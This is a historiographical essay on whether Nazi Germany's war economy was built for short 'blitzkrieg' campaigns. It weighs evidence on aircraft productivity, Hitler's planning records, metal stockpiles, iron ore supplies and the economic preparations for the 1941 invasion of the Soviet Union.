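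### Learning to build a bomber

The most detailed evidence from inside the factories comes from the aircraft industry. Budraß, Scherner and Streb used a state-owned auditing firm's annual reports on seven companies that together made up about half of the industry. Most of the seven built the Junkers Ju 88, a twin-engined bomber.

Historians have usually credited Speer with reducing the number of weapon types, limiting design changes, dropping polishing and lacquering that added nothing to a weapon's effect, and making firms share their methods through committees. In May 1942 the government also replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices.

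Under a cost-plus contract, the state pays a firm whatever it spent plus a percentage as profit, so the firm earns less if it cuts its costs. If the percentage is 5 per cent, a firm that spends 200,000 marks on an aircraft earns 10,000, but only 9,500 if it cuts the cost to 190,000. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm keeps whatever it saves. If the state sets the price at 210,000 marks in advance, the firm earns 10,000 by spending 200,000 and 20,000 by spending 190,000.

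The aviation ministry had recognised this by the end of 1936, after complaints that firms were padding their labour costs. In the spring of 1937 it moved to fixed prices for series production, five years before the general order. A firm could keep the savings as long as its profit stayed below a limit, at first 10 per cent of sales. The ministry's officials repeatedly underestimated how fast costs would fall. In 1942 they apparently thought the Siebel company had nothing left to learn about making wing sets, but Siebel then cut its labour costs by about another quarter. The incentive weakened during the war as the state began to reclaim profits it considered excessive.

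The other reforms had also begun early. In 1938 the ministry told aircraft firms to concentrate on a few types. In the Ju 88 programme Junkers shared its designs and methods with the other companies, most of which made particular parts of the aircraft.

The ministry expected these long production runs to reduce the hours needed to build each aircraft. Since the early 1930s its planners had drawn learning curves, which plot those hours against the number of aircraft already built. In October 1939 the average Ju 88 took 100,000 working hours. By August 1941 the three firms for which figures survive needed 15,317, and by 1942/43 Junkers needed about 7,000.

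Workers can't have done most of this learning, because too few of them stayed. Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its workforce every year, and new recruits came to about 40 per cent. Budraß and his co-authors conclude that managers learned to organise production better. At Siebel the number of workers needed for the final assembly of one bomber fell from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943, after the firm introduced assembly lines.

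They calculate that value added per aircraft worker grew by 17.3 per cent a year in 1938 and 1939, 9.2 per cent in 1940 and 6 per cent in 1941. Under Speer it grew by only 3.5 per cent in 1942 and 3.7 per cent in 1943. Part of this slowdown may not be real. They measured value at current prices while the state was cutting the price of aircraft, so they probably understated the later gains. They acknowledge this and think that longer working hours offset some of the understatement. An understatement would help to explain why the hours needed to build a Ju 88 seem to have halved after August 1941, when measured productivity was growing slowly.

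The division of control over the arms industry is hard to reconcile with the view that Speer's reforms were the main cause of growth in output. The aviation ministry under Göring kept control of aircraft production until March 1944, although Speer set the wider framework. Aircraft made up about 40 per cent of German arms output, and their production followed almost the same path as the overall index. If Speer's reforms had been the main cause, output should have risen noticeably faster in the branches he controlled.

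The plants also grew by adding machines and workers. Before 1941 the firms' fixed assets grew by 18 per cent a year and their manual workforce by 24.5 per cent. In the later years much of the additional labour was foreign, and much of it was forced. Accounts that attribute the "miracle" to good management leave these workers out. By September 1943 foreign civilians made up more than a third of the employees at Junkers. At the Heinkel works in Oranienburg, prisoners from the nearby concentration camp made up 11 per cent of manual workers in September 1942 and 53 per cent in March 1944.

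Budraß, Scherner and Streb warned in 2005 that aircraft might be an exception among arms industries. Their 2009 article, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, again found that aircraft output and productivity had grown much more continuously than Wagenführ's index suggests, and again limited the claim to aircraft. There is no equally detailed evidence here for tanks. Speer's reforms may have mattered more for tanks, since his ministry had direct control of their production and output in 1944 was more than five times its level at the start of 1942.

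### Waste and interference

The German military historian Rolf-Dieter Müller shares Overy's view that poor coordination and interference by the armed forces kept output low. Both think the services did not understand the advantages of mass production. The army, for example, preferred to order its tanks from specialist firms.

Salavrakos, summarising Overy, reports that a Ju 88 needed 4,000 different types of screws and ball bearings, and that designers proposed 18,000 changes to the aircraft in 1942 alone. German industry cut the number of truck types it made from 151 in 1939 to 23 in 1942, and the number of motorcycle types from 150 to 26. Another historian whom Salavrakos cites found that factories halved the weight of raw material they used per unit of finished weapon between 1941 and 1944. Learning could account for some of that, since experienced workshops spoil less metal, but the size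 of the saving also suggests that factories had been wasting a lot of material.

The audit reports contain good evidence for this view too, even though their authors argue against giving much credit to Speer. In 1940 the authorities moved Heinkel's Oranienburg plant from building whole bombers to making wings for the Ju 88. They moved it to a new heavy bomber in 1942 and to fighters in 1944. Its productivity was the highest of the seven firms in 1940, but by 1942 it had fallen below that of most of the others. In 1943 the ministry ordered Henschel, one of the most efficient producers, to prepare for a new heavy fighter. It cancelled the order when the conversion was almost complete and sent the firm back to the Ju 88, and Henschel spent months rebuilding its old production line.

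Tooze and Budraß object that productivity in war industry rose steadily from 1939. If so, there was no accumulated inefficiency for Speer to eliminate in 1942, and the later growth came from experience and earlier investment. Overy accepts that Germany invested heavily before 1942 and sees no conflict between that and his own view, but he disputes the claim about productivity.

His main reply is to compare Germany with Britain and the Soviet Union. Between 1939 and 1942 Britain made more weapons than Germany in almost every major class, from a smaller economy. The Soviet Union made far more still, with a fraction of Germany's steel, aluminium, coal and skilled labour. He argues that poor planning and military interference were working against whatever productivity gains German firms were making.

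Part of this dispute comes from confusing the growth of productivity with its level. A factory that goes from 10 guns per worker to 15 has improved by half but is still far behind a rival that makes 30. Steady growth from a low starting point would be consistent with both Budraß's learning curves and Overy's comparison. The learning curves show that German plants improved quickly at the tasks the government gave them, but not whether those tasks were sensible.

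The comparison with Britain weakens Tooze's argument less than it seems to. Britain could draw on American oil and aircraft, so its own economy is a poor measure of the resources behind its army and air force. Counts of weapons also leave out ammunition, which made up more than a third of German arms output in mid-1940.

The Soviet comparison is much harder to answer. The Soviet Union lost a large part of its territory in 1941 and still made more weapons than Germany, largely because it had moved its arms industry to mass production in the 1930s. It also demanded far greater sacrifices from its people and, according to Broadberry and Harrison's volume, was the only warring power to suffer mass starvation. The comparison therefore supports Overy's claim that Germany could have got more from its steel, but part of the Soviet advantage came from hardship that the German government did not impose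 on Germans.

Ristuccia and Tooze's figures for all metalworking also give Overy some support, although Tooze disagrees with him. They divided the growth of output into the part due to more machines, the part due to more workers, and a remainder that measures how much more the industry produced with the same machines and workers. That remainder was close to zero between 1929 and 1939, but accounted for about 60 per cent of German growth between 1939 and 1944. German metalworking therefore became much more efficient during the war, though the data do not show whether this happened before or after 1942. Its gains were still far smaller than those in the United States, where output per machine tool rose by 131 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in Germany.

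Estimates for individual years still conflict. In Overy's index, arms output per worker fell from 100 in 1939 to 87.6 in 1940 and 75.9 in 1941, recovered to 99.6 in 1942 and reached 160 in 1944. Scherner and Streb agree that productivity fell in 1941 but treat this as a brief interruption, while Overy holds that low productivity began with the war and lasted three years. The two accounts differ most over 1940, when productivity at the seven aircraft firms still rose by 9 per cent.

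Investment and learning explain why spending in 1940 and 1941 produced weapons mainly in later years. Poor organisation better explains why Germany was still behind smaller or poorer economies. Shortages of materials made both problems worse. Historians can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give each explanation, but none depends on German leaders having wanted fewer weapons.

### Was any of the restraint deliberate?

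The strongest remaining evidence of restraint concerns women's employment. A high share of women worked, but arms firms had trouble keeping them. At the aircraft maker Arado, women's share of the workforce fell from 19.9 per cent in 1939 to 15.1 per cent in 1941, and 74 per cent of the female manual workers at its Brandenburg plant left in 1940. The auditors gave no reason, but Budraß and his co-authors suggest that the cause was either bad working conditions or the allowances that the state paid to soldiers' wives, which could reach 85 per cent of the husband's former wage.

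If the allowances were the reason, the government was paying women enough to stay out of factories that needed them, which would fit Mason's view of a regime anxious about its home front. But this was a concession about who would work, and the government tried to make up the loss with foreign and forced labour rather than accept lower output. Overy finds that Hitler wanted much higher military output and tighter limits on consumption, and that the economy repeatedly failed to deliver them.

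## Did Hitler plan for a short war or a long one?

Hitler never set out in writing how long he expected the war to last or how the economy would support it. Historians infer his intentions from a few records of what he wrote or told his commanders between 1936 and 1940, and from what his government was building at the time. The planned date of a war and its expected length are separate questions in these records, since a government that plans to fight in 1943 may still expect to win in six weeks.

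### The Four-Year Plan memorandum

In August 1936 Hitler wrote the memorandum behind the Four-Year Plan and showed it to very few people. He ended by demanding that the armed forces be ready for action and the economy ready for war within four years. He argued that Germany could not feed its people or supply its industry from its own territory, and that the lasting remedy was to acquire more territory. Until then, he wrote, Germany had to make as much as possible at home, whatever the cost, above all fuel, rubber and iron.

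Hitler also rejected stockpiling. He wrote that no country could collect in advance the raw materials for more than about a year of war, and that leaders who managed it would deserve to hang, because the copper in their warehouses should have gone into shells. He expected home production to replace imports and the state to seize metal that was already in use. War, he wrote, would make it possible to mobilise even the last reserves of metal, and this would be purely a question of will. By this reasoning, a country could have low stocks in a long war as well as a short one, although Donges (2024), in *Import Dependence and Strategic War Planning*, lists low stocks among the signs from which Milward inferred a short-war strategy.

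The memorandum is strong evidence that Hitler wanted the whole economy ready for war, but weaker evidence of how long a war he had in mind, since he named no enemy except "Bolshevism" and described no campaign.

### The Hossbach record

On 5 November 1937 Hitler met his war minister, the heads of the three armed services and his foreign minister. The services had been quarrelling over steel, and the navy wanted a decision. Hitler talked about foreign policy instead. Five days later his adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote up the meeting from notes.

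According to Hossbach, Hitler said that Germany could get the space it needed only by force and had to act by 1943 to 1945 at the latest. After that, he argued, its new weapons would be ageing, its rivals would have caught up and it might run short of food. If civil strife or another war tied France down, Germany should strike sooner, against Austria and Czechoslovakia. He wanted the attack on the Czechs to come with lightning speed. He acknowledged that Germany could meet its needs for iron from its own deposits, but not for copper and tin.

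Part of this fits Milward's argument well. Hitler described quick blows against isolated neighbours, timed for moments when the great powers would stay out. But he also gave a latest date six to eight years away, by which the services would have completed their rearmament. Blomberg, the war minister, and Fritsch, the head of the army, objected that Germany must not find itself at war with Britain and France, so his commanders at least did not assume that each war would stay small.

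A. J. P. Taylor thought the meeting was mostly a manoeuvre to overcome conservative resistance to higher arms spending. Even if he was right, the record of the meeting would still be evidence against the blitzkrieg economy thesis, because it would show Hitler trying to raise arms production rather than limit it.

### The conference of 23 May 1939

Hitler spoke most directly about the length of the war to his senior commanders on 23 May 1939, in a meeting that his adjutant Rudolf Schmundt summarized rather than transcribed. Hitler said that he would attack Poland at the first suitable opportunity and that they had to keep it isolated. He was less sure than before that he could avoid a war with Britain, and he warned that such a war would be a life-and-death struggle that Germany could not expect to escape without heavy losses.

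Hitler then said that every government and its armed forces aim for a short war, but that the government must also prepare for one lasting ten to fifteen years. He added that people had always believed wars would be short, and that in 1914 many had thought nobody could pay for a long one. He told the services to direct their armament programmes towards 1943 or 1944.

This is close to a direct denial that Germany had chosen to prepare only for short wars. Hitler could have been exaggerating to keep his commanders working hard, and his words alone do not show that Germany acted on them. But he had no obvious reason to tell the people who would carry out a short-war strategy to prepare for something else. The instruction also fits the investment figures, since Germany was spending heavily on plants that would not deliver weapons until years later.

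In the same record, Hitler's plan for winning was to occupy the Netherlands and Belgium and defeat France, which he said would allow Germany to blockade Britain from the air and with submarines. He did not estimate how long this would take.

### Programmes for the 1940s

The air force and navy were working to timetables that made little sense for a war in 1939. In October 1938, weeks after the Munich agreement gave Germany the Czech borderlands, Göring announced that Hitler had ordered an enormous increase in armaments, including a fivefold expansion of the air force. The air staff planned for about 20,000 aircraft by 1942. In January 1939 Hitler approved the Z Plan, a programme for a fleet with ten battleships, four aircraft carriers and about 250 submarines, and gave it priority over the army and air force. Most of the large ships would not have been ready until the mid-1940s.

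Germany entered the war with 57 submarines. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain and France declared war, Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, wrote that Hitler had assured him he need not expect this war before about 1944. He wrote that the surface fleet could do little more than show that it knew how to die with honour. The navy soon stopped work on most of the big ships.

The battleships in the Z Plan would have been useless against Poland or Czechoslovakia, so the plan shows that Hitler expected to confront Britain, and perhaps the United States, at sea at some point. Germany could not easily invade either country and so had few ways to end such a war quickly, but the plan doesn't show that Hitler expected a long one.

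Germany also had too little steel to build the fleet and the air force together, and too little fuel to operate either at the planned size. A serious plan would have had to choose between them, so the programmes are better evidence of Hitler's ambitions than of a worked-out plan for war in 1944.

### General Thomas and armament in depth

Georg Thomas, head of the armed forces' economic office, made the most persistent case within the military for preparing for a long war. He saw the First World War as proof that the stronger economy would eventually win a war between modern industrial states. On 24 May 1939, the day after Hitler's conference, he told Foreign Ministry officials that Germany had expanded its forces at extraordinary speed, but that this was armament in breadth and Germany was still weak in depth.

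By his own account, Thomas tried in August 1939 to stop the attack on Poland. He took a memorandum to General Wilhelm Keitel, Hitler's chief of staff for the armed forces, arguing that the attack would start a world war that Germany lacked the raw materials and food to sustain. Keitel replied that there would be no world war, because France was too pacifist, Britain too decadent and America too uninterested to fight for Poland. Some days later Thomas returned with charts comparing Germany's resources with those of the Western powers. Keitel showed them to Hitler, who said he did not share these worries now that he had the Soviet Union on his side.

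Thomas wrote this after Germany had lost, when a record of opposing the war was useful. But the government had arrested him in 1944 for his contacts with Hitler's opponents, which is independent reason to believe he had doubts. Documents from before the war also record his complaints.

Germany built the factories and fuel plants that armament in depth required, though more slowly and less systematically than Thomas wanted. He lost the argument about when to use them, since Hitler started the war while many were still under construction. Thomas called the preparations inadequate because he was measuring them against the war he feared, a long one against several great powers, while later historians find them extensive compared with what a few short campaigns would have needed.

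### Fifteen to eighteen months

On the eve of war, British intelligence staff estimated that Germany could hold out for at most 15 to 18 months under a blockade, according to Jonas Scherner's *Die Metallmobilisierung im „Dritten Reich“* (2018), a study of how Germany collected metal during the war. The estimate encouraged the British government to take a hard line, because its leaders could not imagine that Hitler would risk a European war under such conditions.

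The estimate depended heavily on copper and tin. Armies needed copper for the bands that make a shell grip the barrel, and tin for fuses, vehicle parts and food cans. Chemists could make synthetic rubber and oil but not metals, and most of Germany's supply of these metals came from overseas. Germany had enough copper for seven months and enough tin for fourteen. The British knew the size of these stocks fairly accurately, but Germany fought for five and a half years and had more copper and tin in reserve at the end of 1944 than at the start of the war.

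German officials had been preparing for a blockade in ways that did not show up in the stocks. In July 1936, a month before Hitler finished his memorandum, the army's historical institute began a detailed study of how Germany had managed its metals in the First World War. Scherner thinks Göring probably ordered the study. The institute looked at how much metal the government had collected, and which collections had been hard to carry out or had been resented by the public. In the following years the state helped pay for plants that could process scrap and for research into recycling.

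Manufacturers were also using less of the scarce metals. Germany built new power lines almost entirely of aluminium. Steelmakers replaced some of the nickel in stainless steel with chromium and molybdenum, and Donges cites an estimate that substitution cut German nickel consumption by 22 per cent. Stocks therefore lasted longer, and the British were measuring them against a need that had been shrinking.

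Within weeks of the blockade cutting imports, officials began planning a metal collection. In the spring of 1940 they asked the public for spare candlesticks, mugs and door plates as a birthday present for Hitler, which disguised the shortage. Households, offices and firms handed in about 77,000 tonnes, more than double the forecast. Officials began taking church bells in late 1941 and copper power lines in August 1942. Scherner calculated how much of Germany's consumption came from these collections inside Germany.

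| Year | Share of copper consumption (%) | Share of tin consumption (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 7 | 12 |
| 1941 | 6 | 10 |
| 1942 | 28 | 89 |
| 1943 | 30 | 14 |
| 1944 (to August) | 24 | 13 |

The bells account for the extraordinary figure for tin in 1942. Officials had decided to collect them in January 1940 and listed many of the other sources at about the same time. They started with the things that were cheap to collect and did not need replacing, and left the expensive ones for later. The jump in 1942 therefore does not support Milward's view that Germany turned to a long war only after the failure at Moscow.

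They also feared the public's reaction. People had bitterly resented the seizure of household goods in the First World War, and the government kept putting such measures off. Under a 1943 plan, it would remove copper fireboxes from locomotives before it took door handles from private homes, even though each engine would be out of service for two months. This is good evidence for Mason's claim that the leadership feared unrest. But it weakens the thesis's link between that fear and short wars, since the government was as careful in the middle of a long war as at its beginning.

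### Preparation or conquest?

Germany also captured metal, but in *Preparing for the Next Blockade* (2022), Scherner argues that it avoided running out mainly because it had prepared using the lessons of the First World War, and that access to occupied Europe mattered less. On this view, the Western powers were wrong in 1939 to count on a blockade to wear Germany down, at least as far as metals were concerned.

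A rough calculation supports him on copper more than on tin. According to a survey in the History Commons document collection, eight countries that Germany occupied had imported 210,000 tons of copper and 20,000 tons of tin in 1938, and held stocks for no more than six months of their needs. If all had held six months' worth, Germany would have gained about 105,000 tons of copper and 10,000 tons of tin. At the rates of consumption implied by Scherner's figures for 1940, the copper would have lasted a little over four months and the tin about fourteen. Captured tin could therefore have doubled the reserve with which Germany began the war. These figures are upper limits for captured stocks and exclude the ore that Germany went on taking from occupied mines.

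Preparation and conquest also complemented each other. Because German industry had learned to manage with less tin, each captured ton went further. The plans for collecting metal gave officials a fallback, but in June 1940, with France collapsing and large stocks about to fall into German hands, they indefinitely postponed melting the bells. Within about six months they were planning it again, because preparations for invading the Soviet Union were using up metal so quickly.

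A contributor to an online forum discussion of Scherner's article, *German logistics, purchase programs and war booty, reality and alternatives 1935-43*, objects that Germany never used most of the extra mining capacity it had surveyed, so the claim that it would have worked rests on the planners' expectations. A forum post is a weak source, but the objection is fair because wartime projects in Germany often ran late for lack of workers and machinery.

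Other materials have received less detailed study. Schmelzing (2017), in *Did Raw Material Shortages Decide World War Two?*, found that Germany's rubber supplies were surprisingly comfortable from December 1941 to May 1944, and concluded that earlier historians had underestimated what it could obtain. For oil, which cannot be recycled like metal, Germany relied heavily on plants that made fuel from coal.

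### Iron ore and the test at Narvik

Iron ore was the bulkiest import that German industry needed for war. In 1938 Germany imported 21.9 million tonnes and mined 12.3 million tonnes of mostly poorer ore at home. Just over half of the imports by value came from Sweden. Much of that ore travelled by rail to the Norwegian port of Narvik and then by ship down the North Sea, within reach of the British navy. In 1936/37 Germany's largest steel company held only enough ore for one or two months.

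Army officers had worried about this since well before Hitler came to power. In 1928 they proposed opening up German ore deposits, drawing on plans that the war raw materials office had made in 1916. Steel companies refused to invest because the main deposit, at Salzgitter in central Germany, was so poor that smelting its ore took much more coke. In 1937 the Nazi government forced the companies to sell most of their Salzgitter deposits to a new state firm, the Reichswerke "Hermann Göring", which was to mine the ore and smelt it on site.

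Officials chose Salzgitter partly for military reasons, since it was further from the French border than the Ruhr, the centre of German heavy industry. In its 1937 exercises the General Staff had considered scenarios in which Germany lost the Ruhr or suffered massive disruption there. Donges takes this spare capacity as evidence that Germany was preparing for a prolonged war. This is persuasive, because a campaign of a few weeks would not require a second steel industry in the interior. But the army's plans dated from before 1933, so they show what the planners feared more clearly than what Hitler intended.

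In the spring of 1940 the fighting at Narvik stopped shipments of Swedish iron ore, and ice closed the alternative route through the Baltic. The Ruhr steelworks had been taking much less Salzgitter ore than their contracts allowed because it was so expensive to smelt. Now they asked for more, and by the summer they were receiving more than the contracts provided for. For a few months, Salzgitter served as the reserve the planners had intended.

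After Germany captured the iron mines of Lorraine, the steelworks lost interest in Salzgitter again. German mines produced 16.2 million tonnes of iron ore in 1940 but only 10.7 million in 1943, by which time Lorraine was supplying about 31 per cent of the Ruhr's imported ore. Donges concludes that domestic ore helped to prevent a larger fall in steel production in the first year of the war, but that the conquests left it unknown whether Germany could have managed on domestic ore for several years.

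### The gamble of 1939

If Hitler was preparing for a war in the mid-1940s, his decision to fight in 1939 needs explaining. Tooze's explanation is that Germany was losing the arms race. Its rearmament had provoked the other powers to rearm, and by the late 1930s it was likely to end up inferior in aircraft and warships, which required the most industrial capacity. Its early lead in munitions would not last, because its rivals had far more room to expand. In *The Wages of Destruction*, Tooze adds that Germany was already short of foreign currency and steel, and that early in 1939 the government had to cut the armed forces' steel allocation.

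On 22 August 1939, Hitler told his commanders that Germany had nothing to lose, because its economic position meant it could hold out for only a few more years, whereas its enemies had much to lose. He also told them not to fear a blockade, since the east would supply grain, cattle, coal, lead and zinc. The non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union, signed the following night, gave Germany an overland source of raw materials that it had lacked in the First World War.

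Gordon takes land hunger to be Tooze's main explanation of the war. Land hunger can explain why Hitler wanted to fight in the east, but not why he went to war in 1939. The arms race can explain the date, but so can Overy's simpler explanation that Hitler thought Britain and France would not seriously fight for Poland. If Overy is right, Hitler was gambling on a small war and did not intend the large one that followed.

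The speech of 22 August supports both views, since Hitler also said that Western intervention was unlikely. His behaviour in the following days suggests that he understood the risk. On 25 August, after Britain signed an alliance with Poland and Mussolini told him that Italy could not join in, he called off the invasion planned for the next morning. A week later he invaded, although Britain's commitment had not changed. He may have hoped that Britain would back down, but he was willing to attack without knowing whether it would.

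Tooze and Milward agree that Germany had reason to strike early, but Tooze denies that it had worked out a method for winning early.

### Spending the stocks

German metals policy in the first winter of the war shows Hitler choosing between a long war and a short one. From September 1939 officials rationed copper and tin so that stocks, home production and remaining imports would last at least two years. At the beginning of January 1940 they abandoned this rule on Hitler's orders. If necessary, Germany would use up its stocks to expand arms production rapidly and force a victory in the west. According to Scherner, officials expected copper and tin to run out in the second half of 1940, after which they would have to cut supplies to industry drastically unless they found more.

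After a meeting with Göring on 30 January, Thomas recorded that Hitler was convinced a great attack in the west would decide the war in 1940. He expected to capture Belgium, the Netherlands and northern France, with their coal and ore, and had therefore decided to use Germany's raw materials without regard to later years of war.

This was fully a short-war strategy, but Hitler adopted it four months into the war, and it called for maximum output instead of restraint. Germany could take the risk because it had a reserve that officials had built up for a longer war. *Desperate Measures* (2020) argues that economic isolation drives states at war towards riskier strategies, using Germany in both world wars as its examples. That argument fits January 1940 well but does less to explain the attack on Poland, which came before the blockade.

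### The plan that won in 1940

In the winter of 1939-40, Germany's leaders were still preparing for a different campaign from the one they fought. In December Hitler, having seen shell shortages cripple the German offensive in 1914, demanded that industry triple its output of ammunition rather than build more tanks. The army's first plan for the attack was a frontal advance through the Low Countries towards the Channel coast, and many of its senior officers expected it to stall.

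The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser reconstructed the 1940 campaign in the west in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (in German, 1995). General Erich von Manstein, then chief of staff of an army group, proposed sending most of the tanks through the wooded hills of the Ardennes to the sea to cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. The high command thought this reckless and moved him to another post. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying part of the existing plan came down in Belgium. Manstein presented his idea to Hitler in February, and the army adopted a version of it.

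By Frieser's count, Germany attacked with about 2,400 tanks against some 4,200 Allied tanks. Only about a tenth of German divisions were fully motorised, and the rest marched with horse-drawn supplies. After German troops crossed the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May, commanders such as Heinz Guderian drove west faster than their superiors wanted, and Hitler and the high command tried more than once to stop them. The speed of the victory astonished its planners. Frieser concludes that the belief in "blitzkrieg" as a strategy came from the victory over France and did not cause it.

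Frieser's findings are strong evidence against the idea that Germany designed its forces and factories around a new kind of lightning war. Tooze says that two improvisations, the pact with Stalin and Manstein's plan for the 1940 campaign in France, opened the way to the attack on the Soviet Union. If the army had stuck to its original plan and stalled in Belgium, Germany would have been fighting a long war by the autumn of 1940, with its copper and tin nearly gone.

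### Where the accounts conflict

Scherner and Tooze disagree most about the size of the risk. Scherner's evidence suggests that a stalemate in the west would not have brought the quick collapse the British expected. Officials thought the bells alone would yield about seven months' supply of tin, and Germany had other metal to collect. This is good evidence against the claim that Hitler had to win in 1940 or run out of metal. It does not show that Germany could have kept up its 1940 level of arms production during a stalemate, since the collections met much less of the need for copper than for tin. Britain and France would also have been expanding their own production.

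Scherner and Tooze disagree less than they seem to, because Scherner asks whether Germany could keep fighting and Tooze asks whether it could win. Tooze could accept Scherner's conclusion that Germany lost because it had started a war that was bound to draw in a stronger coalition the longer it lasted.

Thomas's complaint about missing depth and Scherner's evidence of preparation can also both be true, because a country can prepare extensively and still not do enough. Frieser's work is compatible with either, since an improvised victory shows that the army had no short-war formula but does not show whether industry was preparing for a long war.

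Hitler hoped for short wars, told his government to prepare for long ones, and began fighting before the preparations were complete. This is hard to reconcile with the blitzkrieg economy thesis. Historians still disagree about whether he went to war when he did mainly because he saw his advantage slipping away or mainly because he misjudged Britain and France. The records of August 1939 support both explanations, and his reasoning may well have shifted between the two from one day to the next.

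## Was the 1941 attack on the Soviet Union built on a short-war economy?

The invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 is the strongest surviving evidence for the blitzkrieg economy thesis. In the year before the attack and the first weeks after it, German leaders let ammunition output fall, lent soldiers to arms factories, and shifted the arms programme towards aircraft for a later war with Britain and the United States. These choices made sense only if the army could beat the Soviet Union by autumn.

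Some historians still defend the thesis in roughly its old form. In the interview *Nature of the German Army*, Geoffrey Wawro argues that Germany was never ready for a long war, and that Hitler hesitated to mobilise fully because he was balancing interests at home against the army's demands. *The German war economy in 1941* (1983), a Texas Christian University doctoral dissertation, blames the defeats in Russia partly on Hitler's wish to spare civilians. Figures for military spending and household consumption cast doubt on that motive, but the preparations for the 1941 campaign fit the thesis much better.

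### A campaign of a few months

In a directive of 18 December 1940, Hitler ordered the armed forces to prepare to crush the Soviet Union in a quick campaign, even before the war with Britain ended. According to *Wehrmacht und Wirtschaftsplanung für das Unternehmen „Barbarossa“* (Lübbers 2010), a study of German plans to exploit the conquered territory, hardly anyone in the German leadership doubted that a few months would be enough. Hitler and the army command agreed that they would destroy the Red Army early and the Soviet state would then collapse. German troops were to occupy the country up to a line from Archangel to Astrakhan, about 300 kilometres west of the Urals.

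Some German officers warned of problems before the attack. An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare describes a General Staff study of August 1940, which found that the Soviets had built an arms industry in the Urals, beyond the reach of the planned advance. They might therefore fight on after losing Moscow, Leningrad and Ukraine. On 28 January 1941 Thomas told General Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, that Germany had only half the tyres it needed and fuel for about two months of combat. Halder wrote in his diary that the purpose of the attack was unclear and that it would not substantially improve Germany's economic potential.

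Neither man pressed the point with Hitler. After Keitel told Thomas that such arguments would not influence Hitler, Thomas softened his forecasts. In February he predicted that the army would overrun three-quarters of the Soviet war industry and that a quick conquest would greatly improve Germany's supplies if the army captured the stocks intact.

An army with two months of fuel could hardly have planned to fight for a year. This supports Milward's explanation of why Germany needed short campaigns. It is weaker support for his view of the economy, since a lack of fuel and rubber would limit an army even if its government had fully mobilized for war.

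### Soldiers on loan to the factories

Germany had too few skilled men to fill both its factories and its regiments. In the winter of 1940-41 the army sent experienced soldiers back to the arms plants on an "armaments holiday" while it trained new recruits. The soldiers were to make weapons for the Soviet campaign, rejoin their units to fight it, and return to the factories after the victory. The German military historian Bernhard Kroener has studied this manpower shortage closely, and the volume of *Germany and the Second World War* on 1939 to 1941, by Kroener, Müller and Umbreit, covers it alongside the economy and the occupied countries.

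Whether such a scheme raises total output depends almost entirely on when the men come back. Suppose a factory has 1,000 skilled workers, 300 of them soldiers on loan from the army, and each worker makes one gun a month. Between October and March the soldiers make 1,800 guns. In April the army recalls them. If they return at the start of September, the factory has lost 1,500 guns, fewer than it gained over the winter. If they are still at the front a year after the recall, it has lost 3,600, and it permanently loses the output of any who are killed.

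In practice the factories delayed releasing the soldiers for as long as they could, which left the new divisions less time to train. When the campaign continued past autumn, the army needed the men it had recalled and many more. *The German war economy in 1941* describes how casualties in Russia led the High Command to draft skilled arms workers without sending qualified substitutes.

German leaders lent soldiers to the factories to get more weapons before the attack, so the scheme is poor evidence that they wanted fewer weapons. It does strongly suggest that they expected a short campaign, because no one expecting to fight through the winter would have relied on it.

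### Weapons for the next war

On 3 July 1941, less than two weeks into the invasion, Halder wrote in his diary that Germany had probably already won. On 14 July, when German troops had not yet taken Smolensk, about two-thirds of the way to Moscow, Hitler issued a directive on what the armed forces would need after defeating Russia. He expected to manage with a much smaller army, though one with more tanks. The main effort in armaments would go to the air force. The navy would get only what it needed against Britain and possibly the United States, which in practice meant submarines.

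Milward's account differs. As Salavrakos summarises it, Germany gave priority in June 1941 to ammunition, guns, tanks and aircraft, and cut back submarines. Aircraft have priority in both accounts, so they conflict mainly over the army and the navy. The output counts that Salavrakos takes from the historian Alfred Mierzejewski show no cut in submarines.

| Year | Ammunition (tons) | Medium tanks | Single-engine fighters | Submarines |
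| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 865,000 | 1,359 | 1,870 | 40 |
| 1941 | 540,000 | 2,875 | 2,852 | 196 |
| 1942 | 1,270,000 | 5,595 | 4,542 | 244 |

Ammunition output fell by 38 per cent in 1941, while the output of tanks, fighters and submarines rose, because the army had large stocks of shells left after the French campaign and thought they would last. This fall is the best evidence for deliberate restraint. Ammunition output more than doubled in 1942, so the factories had probably not been at their physical limit, although some of the increase must have come from new plants and from steel that the government diverted from other uses.

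Weapons and Warfare also reports that output of army weapons fell by an average of 38 per cent between July and December 1941, during the heaviest fighting Germany had yet faced. The article does not list the weapons it counts, and tank output for the whole year doubled, so the fall must have been very uneven. It gives the plausible explanation that industry was working partly for the war in Russia and partly for the coming contest with Britain and America, and could not switch quickly from one to the other.

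Germany faced a long contest with Britain and America. In an interview with the broadcaster and historian Laurence Rees (Rees and Tooze), Tooze follows the German planners' reasoning from one shortage to the next. From the autumn of 1940 they planned a vastly bigger air force to match what Britain and the United States were building. More aircraft would need more rubber and fuel, so the chemical company IG Farben began a plant near Auschwitz that became the largest single investment of the Third Reich, at 600 million marks. Making fuel from coal would in turn need more coal than Germany could supply. The planners therefore wanted the oilfields of the Caucasus, and calmly assumed that the army would reach them by the end of 1941.

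The army had planned to win within the first 500 kilometres. It could finish the campaign in weeks only if it destroyed the Red Army near the border. Tooze describes a complete disconnect between this plan and the economic plans, which depended on an advance several times as deep.

Hitler was planning a short campaign within a long war. This was a short-war strategy, because he meant to knock out the Soviet Union before American production could make a difference. But the economy behind it did not match the one Milward described, in which the government spares civilians by limiting the arms sector. In 1941 the German government moved capacity from shells to aircraft and submarines and kept building new arms plants. It also cut German civilians' rations that spring, weeks before the invasion.

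### The winter of 1941-42

The German timetable failed well before winter. Tooze thinks the plan was probably beyond rescue by early August, after dozens of Soviet divisions stopped the German centre around Smolensk. The German army could no longer advance on all three fronts at once, and it needed a pause to re-equip, which gave the Red Army time to recover. On 31 July Thomas admitted to his inspectors that his office had expected the operations to go faster.

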